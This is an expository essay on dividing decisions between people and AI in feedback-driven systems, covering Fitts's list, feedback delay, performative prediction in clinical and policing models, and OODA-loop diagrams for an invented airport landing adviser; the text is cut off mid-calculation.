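# Dividing decisions between people and machines in AI-enabled systems built on feedback

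## What is divided when people and machines decide together

An AI-enabled system has at least one function that depends on a trained model, which is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules written by a programmer. The system also includes the people, other software and equipment around the model. Decisions usually involve several of these parts. A sensor picks something up, the model turns the reading into an estimate, a person weighs the estimate, and another machine may carry out the person's order.

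Each of these pieces is a decision function: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action or carrying the action out. The system's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts and their connections, determines which part performs each function and what information that part receives. Function allocation is the design choice behind that arrangement, the choice of which functions a person performs, which a machine performs and which they share. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a literature review from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the usual aim as exploiting the strengths of people and machines while limiting the effect of their weaknesses. Designers could skip function allocation if full automation were both necessary and achievable, but few real systems meet both conditions.

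The running example is an invented airport where a controller brings arriving aircraft to the runway in a planned order. A pilot who had not planned to land there radios for permission to do so. An AI adviser uses radar tracks and flight plans to predict when each aircraft can reach the runway, then proposes a new landing sequence that includes the newcomer. The controller accepts the proposal or makes another plan, then radios instructions to the pilots, who follow them. The adviser has no access to the radio, so only the controller hears anything the pilot says about fuel or a sick passenger. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (2018) uses the term "unknown knowns" for such information, which is outside the machine's scope but known to the human decision-maker.

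The system's design determines how much say the controller keeps. She is in the loop if nothing happens until she approves the new sequence. She is on the loop if the system sends out the sequence by itself while she supervises and can intervene. People are out of the loop if they have no part during operation and influence the system only by designing, training and testing it beforehand. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) gives the example of always-on systems that respond to threats too quickly for anyone to supervise in real time, which confines people to work such as training the system offline or in simulation.

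These labels are coarse (engineers also use finer scales of automation), and they apply to one function at a time. Software may track the aircraft with nobody in the loop while the choice of sequence needs the controller's approval. The labels also describe authority rather than ability, so a controller who has the right to intervene but no time to read the proposal still counts as on the loop, even though they can contribute little.

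### Fitts's list

Research on function allocation began with this same problem of getting aircraft onto a runway. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* for the Air Navigation Development Board, a U.S. government body planning the country's future air traffic system. The ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor, spent the summer of 1950 visiting operational sites and studying how controllers used the information they had. They found that the bottleneck was at the runway and in the air just around it. They concluded that the largest gains of the next decade would come from better control within 30 to 50 miles of the airport, where the task is to form aircraft arriving in any order into a regular landing sequence.

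Deciding what equipment to build for that task meant deciding first what people should do and what machines should do. The psychologists sketched four possible systems. Control could be fully automatic, or automatic with a human monitor. It could be semi-automatic, with people routinely performing certain critical functions. Or people could keep primary control and get much better displays, computers and communications to help them. To inform the choice they compared human abilities with those of the machines of their day, and eleven short statements from that comparison became the most famous part of the report. (Entries that share a row below have no special connection.)

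| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
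| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The psychologists claimed less for this list than many later readers did. They admitted that some of their claims about human capacity were little better than informed opinion, and they warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. They also named factors that a comparison of abilities leaves out, including cost, training, the upkeep of skills and the length of a working life. On the last point, controllers had told them that fifteen years was a long time to last in the job.

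The report said bluntly that people make poor monitors of automatic machines, because long stretches of inactivity leave them bored and inattentive, and sometimes asleep. It said engineers should therefore consider having machines monitor people instead and stop them from making dangerous mistakes. But it presented even this as a hypothesis for researchers to test in power plants and military lookout posts.

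### From leftovers to iterative design

Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and give the operator everything else. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, spell out this reading and trace the list's nickname, MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"), to 1970. Practice was much the same. By 1999, according to Hollnagel and Cacciabue, whom they quote, machines usually collected the data and ran the automatic controls. Operators were left to work out what state the system was in, diagnose faults, plan and decide. These tasks are demanding, but which ones are left depends on what engineers managed to automate, and only by luck do they add up to a job that one person can do well.

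The rule also sets no fixed limit on what machines take over. Jordan, an early critic, objected in 1963 that once a person becomes comparable to a machine, a machine can replace that person. Fitts had seen the difficulty in 1962. He reasoned that anyone who understands how a person performs a function has a model of it and can presumably build a device or write a program that does the same, so failure to build one only shows a gap in psychology. On this reasoning, people keep only the work that engineers cannot yet describe. Trained models loosen even that limit, because a model can learn a function from examples when nobody has explained how people perform it. De Winter and Dodou noted in 2011 that machine learning had already given computers inductive reasoning, one of the six human strengths on the list.

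The nuclear industry tried to develop a procedure for allocating functions, rather than leaving people whatever was not automated. In *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) complained that designers absorbed in technical problems quickly forget the people who will use, operate and maintain the machine. Simple technologies had worked despite this neglect, because people adapt and slow development left time for many rounds of trial, but Pulliam and colleagues expected it to cause more trouble in complex ones.

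Pulliam and colleagues' method treats an allocation as a hypothesis. For each function, the design team asks whether automation is mandatory and technically feasible, then whether a human must perform the function and whether a human can. To help the team answer, one checklist covers conditions hostile to people, such as radiation, cold and noise, and another covers tasks beyond human limits. If the answers don't settle the matter, the team can divide the function and allocate the parts separately. It then tests the provisional result by checking whether the operator can meet the performance requirements, whether the cost is acceptable, whether the operator gets enough support for the thinking involved, and whether the job is satisfying. Pulliam and colleagues called the allocation problem intractable and promised an orderly treatment of it, not a final solution. A late step in their procedure,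 specifying "the residual role of man", still follows the older habit of giving people whatever is left over.

Allocating functions is no longer seen as something designers can do once and finish. The Commission's current guidance still draws its technical basis from work done in 1983, and according to *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, the lesson of that period was that allocation is a dynamic, iterative design problem. The review's example of a burst tube in a steam generator shows how allocation can vary within a single event. The reactor should shut down automatically, but if it does not, the operator shuts it down. The operator then follows a written procedure to isolate the damaged generator, and automation could take over those steps while the operator attends to harder decisions. Meanwhile natural circulation, a physical process, moves cooling water over the fuel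 without action by people or machines.

*Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) similarly argues that allocation should be an explicit early stage of design, that the eventual users should take part, and that choices should be expressed in terms of risk. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) gives a reason for starting early that applies to AI in particular. AI tools are likely to profoundly change how people and systems interact, and operators must be able to coordinate with them. If a team first considers coordination after the software is built, it can change little except the training.

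### The dispute over lists

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticize the assumption behind every list of this kind, that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the work. They argue that automation changes the work qualitatively and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to it, so a list of who does what misses the effect that matters. Instead of asking how to allocate tasks, they ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

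The landing adviser shows how such a change comes about. A controller who builds the landing sequence herself has to find out where every aircraft is and how much room each pilot has. When the adviser does the planning, she no longer learns these things along the way. She also has a new task, judging a plan she did not make, and she has less knowledge to judge it with. Her job may well have become harder, even though a count of tasks would show only that one had moved to the machine.

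Fitts's own report describes how, before the computer age, most air-route control centres had new boards for tracking flights, arranged so that the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. Assistants could therefore help less, and they learned little of the controller's job as they worked. The Civil Aeronautics Administration faced the prospect of opening special schools to teach what assistants at the old boards had learned by watching. Training would not have appeared on any list of functions drawn up for the old boards.

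De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains the allocations designers have already made, not as a guide to new ones. They judge it by six criteria: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. Its central regularity is that functions go to machines where machines surpass people, which fits the record in aviation, robotics and car driving. They concede that the list leaves out a great deal, including fatigue, motivation, the connections between functions, and tasks that neither party does well, but they see no merit in a model that describes every possible case only because it has enough variables to do so. They object in turn that advice about teamwork between people and machines gives an engineer no way to decide whether to automate a given function, and that it is hard to see what observation would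 refute it.

They add that the critics overlook how much the 1951 report predicted, including the loss of skills and the trouble people have in taking over from a failed machine. This is true, but neither warning is among the list's eleven statements, so it supports the report more than the list. The defence has a larger gap. If a theory predicts that designers will automate whatever machines do better, it describes the habit that Dekker and Woods object to, but it cannot show that the habit is a good one. Fitts himself called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

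A more recent critique, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), goes further and charges that human engineering aimed from the beginning to make people perform more like the machines beside them. That charge does not fit the 1951 report well, because the report's foreword endorses the principle that "machines should be made for men" and warns against any theory of human behaviour that relies on the machine model alone.

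Still, de Winter and Dodou are right that system builders need more than "get along together," which does not settle whether the adviser or the controller puts the aircraft in order. Someone has to decide that before the software is built. A comparison of abilities is a reasonable first guess if the team measures the abilities of the actual model and the actual people instead of copying them from the 1951 list.

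The old division of work has lasted. Few of the 123 sources in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* cite Fitts's list outright, but nearly all of those that discuss keeping people in the loop would leave decisions to people and routine work to machines. This agreement about who should decide does not show who decides better. The review attributes the agreement to machines' lack of judgment and expertise. That explanation depends on what machines could do when the sources were published, so it needs checking against each new model.

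### Three questions for the designer

The history and the dispute leave the designer of the landing adviser with three questions. The first is whether the result of a decision returns to whoever made it. After the controller accepts a sequence, the gaps between aircraft widen or close, and the newcomer lands on time or late. If those measurements reach whoever chooses the next action, that party can correct the plan; otherwise the plan depends entirely on the first prediction. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* adapts John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) into a decision cycle in which feedback data are an explicit output of every action. It relies on those data to validate what person and machine can handle together.

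Fitts and colleagues offered a rule for assigning each function that has held up better than their list. Other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, near the point where the information arises. The pilot has the fuel gauge, the controller has the wider traffic picture and whatever the pilot has told her, and the adviser has its predicted arrival times. If the adviser makes the whole choice, the information the pilot gave by radio goes unused. Without the adviser, the controller has to work out every arrival time herself.

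The person assigned part of a decision may not be able to perform it. A procedure can name the controller as the one who approves each sequence, but she can meaningfully approve it only if she has time to examine the proposal and knows the traffic well enough to see what is wrong with it. Fitts and colleagues wrote that nobody can decide intelligently in an emergency without adequately understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. The same condition applies to the unplanned arrival.

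## Choose between open-loop and feedback-driven design

An open-loop system acts on a plan or prediction and does not use the measured result to correct itself. A toaster with a timer is open loop because it heats for two minutes whatever colour the bread turns. In a feedback-driven (closed-loop) system, the measured result of each action shapes later actions. A thermostat, for example, keeps the heating on while the room is still cold. The landing adviser's system can combine both. The proposed sequence is a prediction, but a controller who later sees two aircraft drawing too close can tell one pilot to slow down.

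### The same error with and without feedback

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a system should produce an output of 100, and its designer believes that the output always equals the command, so the open-loop design sends a command of 100. The real system responds at only 80% of the modelled strength, and an outside disturbance subtracts 5. The output is 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75, an error of 25. The error stays at 25 for as long as these conditions last, because nothing in the system compares the output with the target.

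Proportional feedback, the simplest kind, adds a correction to the command in proportion to the error. If e is the error and K is the gain (the strength of the correction), the command becomes 100 + Ke. Then

e = 100 − [0.8 × (100 + Ke) − 5] = 25 − 0.8Ke

and solving for e gives

e = 25 / (1 + 0.8K).

With K = 4, the error falls to 25/4.2, or about 6. The designer doesn't need to know about the weak response or the disturbance to get this improvement. If the response dropped to 60%, the open-loop error would rise from 25 to 45, while the error with feedback would rise from about 6 to about 13. Some error always remains because a proportional correction is zero when the error is zero. A higher gain shrinks the remaining error, and engineers can remove it by adding up past errors and correcting for the total as well.

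Skogestad (2009), in *Feedback*, ran a similar comparison on a simulated process. His alternative to feedback was feedforward control, which measures a disturbance and calculates a correction from a model without checking the result. When the process had half its modelled strength, feedforward supplied half the correction needed. At double the modelled strength, it overcorrected so much that the result was as bad as with no control. The feedback controller performed almost equally well in both cases. Skogestad also recalls that engineers at the Bell laboratory in the 1920s struggled to build accurate enough telephone amplifiers until 1927, when Harold Black fed the output back and made the amplifier's accuracy almost irrelevant. A trained model in a new setting is at least as hard to predict as those amplifiers, which is a good reason to measure the results of its decisions.

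### What delay does to feedback

Feedback works only if the measurement is recent enough. Suppose a disturbance has just produced an error of 25, and at each step the system corrects by 1.2 times the last error it measured. If the measurement is current, each new error is the old one minus 1.2 times itself, so it shrinks to a fifth of its size and changes sign. If the measurement is one step old, the rule becomes

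e(n+1) = e(n) − 1.2 × e(n−1)

and the same correction produces growing swings (illustrative, rounded):

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, current measurement | 25 | −5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error, measurement one step old | 25 | 25 | −5 | −35 | −29 | 13 | 48 | 32 | −25 | −64 |

Between steps 2 and 3, the system subtracts another 30 even though it has already overshot to −5, because it is still using the old reading of 25. From then on it keeps correcting errors it has already corrected, and the swings grow without limit.

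The mathematical paper *Optimality and sustainability of delayed impulsive harvesting* (2022) gives the general rule. If the measurement is k steps old, the errors die away only when the correction factor is below 2cos(kπ/(2k+1)). This limit is 1 for a delay of one step, about 0.62 for two and about 0.45 for three. A designer who cannot get fresher data can therefore still use feedback, but has to correct more gently and accept a slower recovery.

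The rule also shows why faster decisions help less than they seem to. If measurements always take ten seconds to arrive, a system that speeds up from one decision every ten seconds to one every two goes from using data one step old to using data five steps old. The limit on each correction falls from 1 to about 0.28, so acting five times as often allows only about 40% more correction in the same time. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) reports that critics of Boyd's OODA loop similarly object that it leaves out system delays and so overemphasizes speed.

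Skogestad's simulation gave similar results. A feedback controller designed to respond in about one second coped with a one-second delay, oscillated at two seconds and became unstable at three, while the delay hardly affected feedforward. He adds that a more sophisticated controller cannot remove this limit. The only option is to change the system, for example by adding measurements or more inputs that the controller can adjust.

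At the invented airport, an aircraft takes time to slow down after the controller's instruction. If she sees no change on the radar and gives a second instruction too early, the gap becomes wider than she wanted. The adviser can also be unsteady for reasons other than delay. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses a similar imaginary landing adviser, and the failures it lists include a recommended sequence that changes too often. Two aircraft with nearly equal predicted arrival times might swap places whenever an estimate moves by a second. One remedy the paper discusses for such instability is hysteresis, which here would mean keeping the current sequence until another is better by a set margin. This gives the controller a steadier plan, though it is sometimes slightly worse than the best one available.

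### When open loop is the better design

Feedback can respond only after an error has occurred. A process-control chapter from UC Santa Barbara lists this among its drawbacks, along with poor performance when delays are long and the difficulty that some quantities can't be measured while the process is running. An open-loop design makes sense when nobody can get a usable measurement during operation, or when the result comes too late to change anything. For example, if an aircraft is short of fuel, its landing time will show whether the controller put it in the right place in the landing order, but by then she can't move it.

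Open-loop control also suits a process that people know very well. An airport can switch its lights on by a table of sunset times, because sunset is predictable and does not depend on the lights. But this condition is hard to meet, because the designer must know the disturbances as well as the process. Skogestad's feedforward controller was perfect only while its model was exactly right. Open-loop control also cannot be used on a naturally unstable process. Skogestad gives the example of an oil pipeline in which the flow tends to sputter. Years of modelling had brought only limited improvement, but a simple feedback controller on a valve kept the flow steady.

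Many systems combine the two designs. The adviser can predict how an unplanned arrival will affect the aircraft behind it and propose changes before any gap closes. The controller can then use radar to correct for errors in the prediction.

### Three loops at different speeds

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) breaks a control loop down into sensing, decision-making and intervention. In a self-driving car, AI performs all three and the result of a steering movement shows up almost at once. A model that approves credit also decides quickly, but the lender may wait years to learn whether the borrower repays. "The system has feedback" therefore says little until the designer adds what someone measures and when. An AI-enabled system usually needs at least three loops. For the landing adviser they might look like this (times illustrative):

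| Loop | What is measured | By whom | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction during operation | Positions, speeds and gaps between aircraft | Radar and tracking software, with the controller watching | Seconds |
| Supervision by people | Whether proposals fit the traffic, how often controllers change them, and the delays that follow | The controller on duty and her supervisor | Minutes to hours |
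| Retraining | Predicted against actual landing times over many days | The engineers responsible for the model | Weeks to months |

Each loop catches errors that the others miss. Radar shows when a gap is too small, but it doesn't show that the adviser always underestimates how long heavy aircraft take in a strong headwind. A controller may notice this after a few windy shifts. Engineers can correct it in the next version of the model, but that is too late for aircraft already in the air. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly treats work with AI as nested control loops rather than as a machine process with a human checkpoint, though it offers this as a design framework, not a tested theory.

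*Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* separates the lag between input data and action from the lag between action and the use of feedback. A faster computer shortens only the first lag. The paper also distinguishes a system's outputs from its impacts. If the adviser's arrival times became more accurate but airport delays stayed the same, a team that measured only accuracy would count this as success.

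### Drift, and outcomes that nobody sees

Models are retrained mainly because of drift, a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) distinguishes drift with outside causes from drift that the model causes through the decisions it supports, and points out that real systems usually have both. A new type of aircraft would change landing times whether or not the airport used an adviser. But controllers who follow the adviser may also start spacing aircraft differently, and then the old traffic records no longer describe current traffic.

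Drift of the second kind can make a good model look bad. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond to an alert with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The alert was right, but it looks like a false alarm in the record because the treatment prevented the predicted drop.

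Suppose the model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would have deteriorated without treatment. If doctors prevent 30 of those 40 cases, only 10 alerts appear correct, and the apparent success rate is 10% instead of 40%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the model's apparent sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) was off by about 40% and the apparent share of correct alerts by about 65%, although the model had not changed. Engineers who retrain on such records may teach the model to ignore the signs that made its alerts useful, which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls "updating away useful signals".

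Hospitals can recover the missing outcomes by withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients. This gives an unbiased measurement, but it may put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the alerts. Hospitals could instead join a trial in which only some units have the model, though Balcarcel and colleagues note that trials can take years and that the model may be out of date by the end.

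Ansari and colleagues propose calculating what would have happened without the model by estimating how much harm the extra treatment prevented and adding it back. In the example above, treatment prevented harm in 3% of all patients and the model raised alerts for 10%, so the corrected success rate is 10% + (3%/10%) = 40%. This depends on knowing the true effect of the treatment, which requires that no unrecorded factor influenced both who received it and how they fared. Nobody can test that assumption from the records alone. The method also works only for yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient or hospital visit, so it would not suit an adviser that continually updates its predictions.

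### Predictions that confirm themselves

Control engineers add feedback on purpose, while much machine learning research treats it as a hazard. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) notes this difference and points out that closed-loop systems can have desirable properties that open-loop systems lack. The two views are compatible because they concern different kinds of feedback. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a target that somebody chose independently. A model that learns from the results of its own decisions has no such fixed reference, because those decisions partly produced the data that should correct it.

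Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. Other transplant patients are refused for the same reason, and after retraining the model predicts a survival chance of 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital has no new data on transplant patients who received it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains more generally that decisions can reduce the data collected on a group until the group disappears from the training set, and that the effect may not be noticeable until the model has been in use for some time.

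Researchers call predictions that change what they predict "performative". *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) recounts that repeated retraining in such cases converges on a single stable model if a quantity ρ is below 1 and certain other assumptions hold. Roughly, ρ measures how strongly a change in the model changes the data, relative to how sharply the training objective penalises a departure from the best fit. Without these conditions, retraining can diverge, as the delayed corrections did.

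Convergence offers limited reassurance, because at the stable point a model fits the data that its own use produces. The ECMO model's prediction of 0% is stable in this way. Every refused patient dies, so further retraining changes nothing. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) adds that convergence does not show how uncertain the model's estimates are, because uncertainty also passes from one round of retraining to the next. Data from outside the loop can help. For example, language models trained repeatedly on generated text can degenerate, but *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise them.

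A police programme in Chicago shows how hard it can be to tell whether a prediction has confirmed itself. In 2013 the police department piloted a list of 426 people it estimated to be at the highest risk of gun violence, and referred them to local commanders for preventive action. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not, and found them neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. In *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime*, Mathbabe (2016) complains that the police had cited the share of arrested people who were on the list as evidence of its accuracy.

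That evidence is circular if the list influenced whom the police arrested, and it is unclear from the study whether it did. Statewatch (2016) reproduces a passage in which the higher arrest rate held "regardless of the increased contact" with police, so extra contact alone does not explain it. But detectives may also have used the list to find suspects in unsolved shootings, which a count of contacts would miss. Either way, arrests were a poor measure for a programme meant to reduce gun violence, and the independent measure, whether people were shot, showed no benefit.

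### Judging results through the same data

A related problem is that people may judge a decision's results using the same data that produced the decision. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) warns that military commanders may come to rely on the AI systems that recommended an operation to infer its effects, so an error in the data would affect both the decision and the assessment of its results. The essay does not include a case in which this effect was measured.

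Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics and blood tests, and these orders enter the patient's record. A model that reads the record could therefore appear to predict sepsis when it is only picking up the doctors' suspicion. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* checked for this at four U.S. sites using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 overall, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when it had to predict sepsis before doctors suspected it.

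The effect was small there, but it varies with the measure. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, counting only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics and blood cultures slightly lowered the AUROC under one definition of sepsis and did not lower it under two others. Moving the cut-off earlier, to before the first lactic acid test, lowered it to 0.75 under one of those two. The scoring method can matter even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covered 31,951 hospital stays and reported an AUROC of 0.86 when using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when counting every prediction. Doctors see the predictions as they arrive and don't know which will be the highest, so the lower figure is closer to what they see on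 the ward.

### Does speed turn the loop into a line?

White (2026), of the U.S. Army War College, argues in *Untying the OODA Loop* that the push for speed is turning military decision loops into one-way "predict-act" sequences. Software first merges observation and interpretation into instant recognition, as in the F-35 fighter, whose computers combine several sensors into one picture on the pilot's visor. It then begins to forecast what the enemy will do. In the last stage, any prediction above a certain confidence level triggers action, and people's only decision is to set that level in advance.

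RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025) argues for automated, near-instantaneous decisions, and the second part of INSS's *Losing the Loop* agrees with White that human judgement moves into design and policy as autonomy increases. But White's examples support a narrower claim than his image of a straight line. He cites air-defence systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which track an incoming threat, predict its path and fire automatically. Tracking is a form of feedback, since each new sensor reading corrects the previous prediction. A drone that steers itself onto a target also keeps adjusting its course. These weapons still correct themselves during operation, but no person decides between the prediction and the shot.

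White's main cautionary example, the stock market "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, seems even less like a one-way sequence of steps. He says competing trading algorithms wiped out roughly a trillion dollars in minutes. If so, each algorithm was reacting to prices that others had just moved, creating a feedback loop too fast for anyone to interrupt. The "flash war" he fears would be the same kind of loop, with each side's automatic response triggering the other's.

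More feedback of the same fast kind would not have stopped the crash, which affects the choice of remedy. White recommends circuit breakers, restraint as the automatic default and a higher confidence threshold in ambiguous crises. All three could help, but a threshold works only if the confidence scores reflect how often the predictions are right, and White warns that models trained on past data miss unprecedented events. Someone has to compare confident predictions with what happened and reset the threshold, which is the slower supervision loop again. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare* proposes a design of this kind, which keeps the decision cycle and places a human supervisor above it. White has shown that predict-act systems exist, but a handful of examples cannot establish how many military decisions are shifting to this approach.

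### When people teach the model

The word "loop" can also make a person's role sound stronger than it is. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it can make a system sound safe without describing what the person does. The paper distinguishes keeping someone in the loop, which means giving them information, from a control loop, in which measurements flow one way and instructions flow back. It argues that AI decision systems lack this return path. Adding a human reviewer can also remove legal protection, even if the reviewer does very little, because some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

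Wilson and colleagues accept that a model learning from people's corrections to its answers is a real loop. But they say that such learning loops are not designed to provide oversight, and for individual decisions they are right. If the adviser sends a bad sequence straight to the pilots and the controller then marks it as wrong, her correction may improve next month's version, but it doesn't help the aircraft already following that sequence.

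The claim is less secure over a longer period. A few hundred rejected sequences might show that the adviser does badly in strong winds, and a manager could then switch it off on windy days. That would be oversight based on evidence from the learning loop. It would still depend on a manager who reads the records and has the authority to act, since retraining alone gives nobody that authority. The records could also mislead the manager. If controllers accept most proposals out of habit, the adviser will be retrained as though they had agreed with those proposals.

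The claim that decision systems have no return path is too broad, because landing aircraft and treating patients both produce results that people can measure and act on. Lending fits the criticism better, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Wilson and colleagues argue from concepts and earlier literature, and they propose surveys and workplace observation as the next step. Until such studies exist, a designer has to check each system individually. For the landing adviser, the designer would check whether the controller's rejection stops the instructions from reaching the pilots or is only stored for the next round of training.

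## Draw the decision loops into the architecture

A designer has to follow a controller's rejection through the system to find out whether it stops an instruction or only ends up in a training file. This is easier with a drawing that shows which person or machine performs each part of the decision, what they receive and where the result goes. Boyd's OODA loop is a common starting point, but the usual drawing leaves out some of the connections a designer needs most.

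### Boyd's own diagram

Boyd was a U.S. Air Force colonel who studied fighter combat. People usually picture his decision loop as a circle of observing, orienting, deciding, acting and then observing again. In *Engineering In and For Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2026), a magazine issue from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), Rick Dove and Mike Yokell point out that Boyd never drew this circle. He talked about the loop for about fifteen years before drawing it, and his only diagram of it is much richer.

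In that diagram, observation takes in outside information, changing circumstances and the effects of the party's own actions. Orientation interprets these observations. Boyd put five things in it: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that combine them. For an organisation, Dove and Yokell read "genetic heritage" as its hard-wired policies and infrastructure. They also have alternatives developed during orientation, so the decision step is mostly picking one and choosing when to act on it. Boyd labelled the decision a hypothesis and the action a test.

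Two arrows labelled "implicit guidance and control" also leave orientation. One bypasses the decision step and goes to action. A person who recognises a situation responds in a way that has worked before, without weighing alternatives. Dove and Yokell quote Chet Richards, who worked with Boyd, as saying that most actions happen this way. The other arrow goes back to observation, because expectations affect what people look for. Dove and Yokell give the example of an experiment in which people counting the catches in a basketball video fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk among the players.

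The circle shows orientation as one of four steps, but in Boyd's diagram it shapes the other three. If the controller at the invented airport expects a quiet shift, she may check fewer aircraft, think of fewer sequences and fall back on routine sooner. A designer who looked only at the moment of approval would miss these effects.

### From four boxes to working parts

*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) matches each part of the loop to a human ability. People perceive their surroundings, understand and predict, choose a course of action in light of their goals, and carry it out. Blaha, in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, draws a matching loop for machines. Machines observe through sensors and data feeds, and they differ from people mostly in how they orient. Blaha replaces genetic heritage with chip architecture,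 cultural traditions with the operating system, and previous experience with "machine intelligence", which includes databases, algorithms and whatever the machine has learned.

The first two replacements won't help a designer much, since the operating system has little effect on which landing sequence the adviser proposes. The training data and the objective that engineers set for the model matter far more, and engineers can keep a record of both. For the landing adviser, the parts of the loop could become these elements (an illustrative allocation):

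| Part | Input | Output | Responsible | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Radar tracks, flight plans, radio messages | A current picture of the traffic | Tracking software; the controller for anything said by radio | Each item with its source and time |
| Orient | The traffic picture, learned patterns, the controller's experience | Predicted arrival times and possible sequences | The adviser; the controller for what only she knows | Model version, predictions and their uncertainty |
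| Decide | Possible sequences | One sequence and the moment to issue it | The controller | The choice, the rejected proposal and the time |
| Act | The chosen sequence | Instructions to pilots | The controller | Each instruction and the pilot's reply |
| Practised response | A familiar trigger, such as a fuel emergency | A prepared action, such as giving that aircraft priority | The controller, under a standing rule | The trigger and whether she applied the rule |

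The last row is easy to forget because the simple circle omits it. If the controller acts from habit, there may be no decision to log, and an investigator later finds an instruction with no recorded reason. A controller who approves every proposal without reading it is also acting from habit, although the log shows a decision each time. Software can take the shortcut too, as an air-defence weapon does when it fires as soon as a track meets preset conditions. Designers can set a different level of automation for each row.

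### Two loops at different speeds

The landing adviser needs two loops, because the software and the controller each observe, orient, decide and act. Larwood and colleagues draw both in what they call an OODA² diagram, following a 2022 paper by LaMonica, Drnec and Miller. The loops may run at very different speeds. Every arrow from one party to the other ends at the receiver's observe step, which prevents the common mistake of drawing an arrow directly from the machine's decision to the person's decision. The controller has to notice a proposal and make sense of it before she can approve it.

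Here is how the two loops might run when an unplanned arrival calls (times illustrative):

| Time | Controller | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Observes: hears the pilot's request | Repeats its loop every 5 seconds for the aircraft it already has |
| 5 s | Acts: enters the newcomer in the system | Observes: receives the entry |
| 5–10 s | Orients: asks the pilot about fuel | Orients and decides: predicts arrival times and selects a sequence |
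| 10 s | Is still talking to the pilot | Acts: displays the sequence |
| 25 s | Observes: reads the proposal | Recalculates every 5 seconds |
| 50 s | Decides: accepts it or makes her own plan | Recalculates every 5 seconds |
| 65 s | Acts: enters her choice and radios the pilots | Observes: receives her choice |

By the time she acts, the proposal is 55 seconds old and the adviser has recalculated 11 times. An aircraft flying at 180 knots has covered 2.75 nautical miles. Suppose each recalculation has a 5% chance of changing the sequence, independently of the others. The proposal she is studying then survives with probability

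0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57,

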